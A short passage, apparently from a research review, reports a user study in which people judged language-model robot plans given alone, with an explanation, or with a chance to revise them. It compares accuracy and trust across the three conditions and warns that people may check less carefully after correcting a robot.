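| What people received | Plans judged correctly | Trust afterwards (out of 7) |
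|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 3.85 |
| The plan and an explanation | 88% | No significant difference |
| A chance to have the plan revised | 69% | 4.45 |

The explanation improved accuracy without clearly changing trust. But it stated whether the plan was correct, and people read it before giving their verdict. The 88% accuracy therefore mostly shows that people can use an answer they have been given, and they still misjudged about one plan in eight.

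In these studies, letting people revise a plan came closest to raising trust more than accuracy. People chose a step, and the same language model rewrote the plan from there. Trust was higher and accuracy lower than with the plan alone, but neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may check a plan less carefully after having it revised. Someone who corrects a robot in words, as RT-H and Hi Robot allow, could likewise stop watching just after the correction, when they most need to see whether the robot has followed it.
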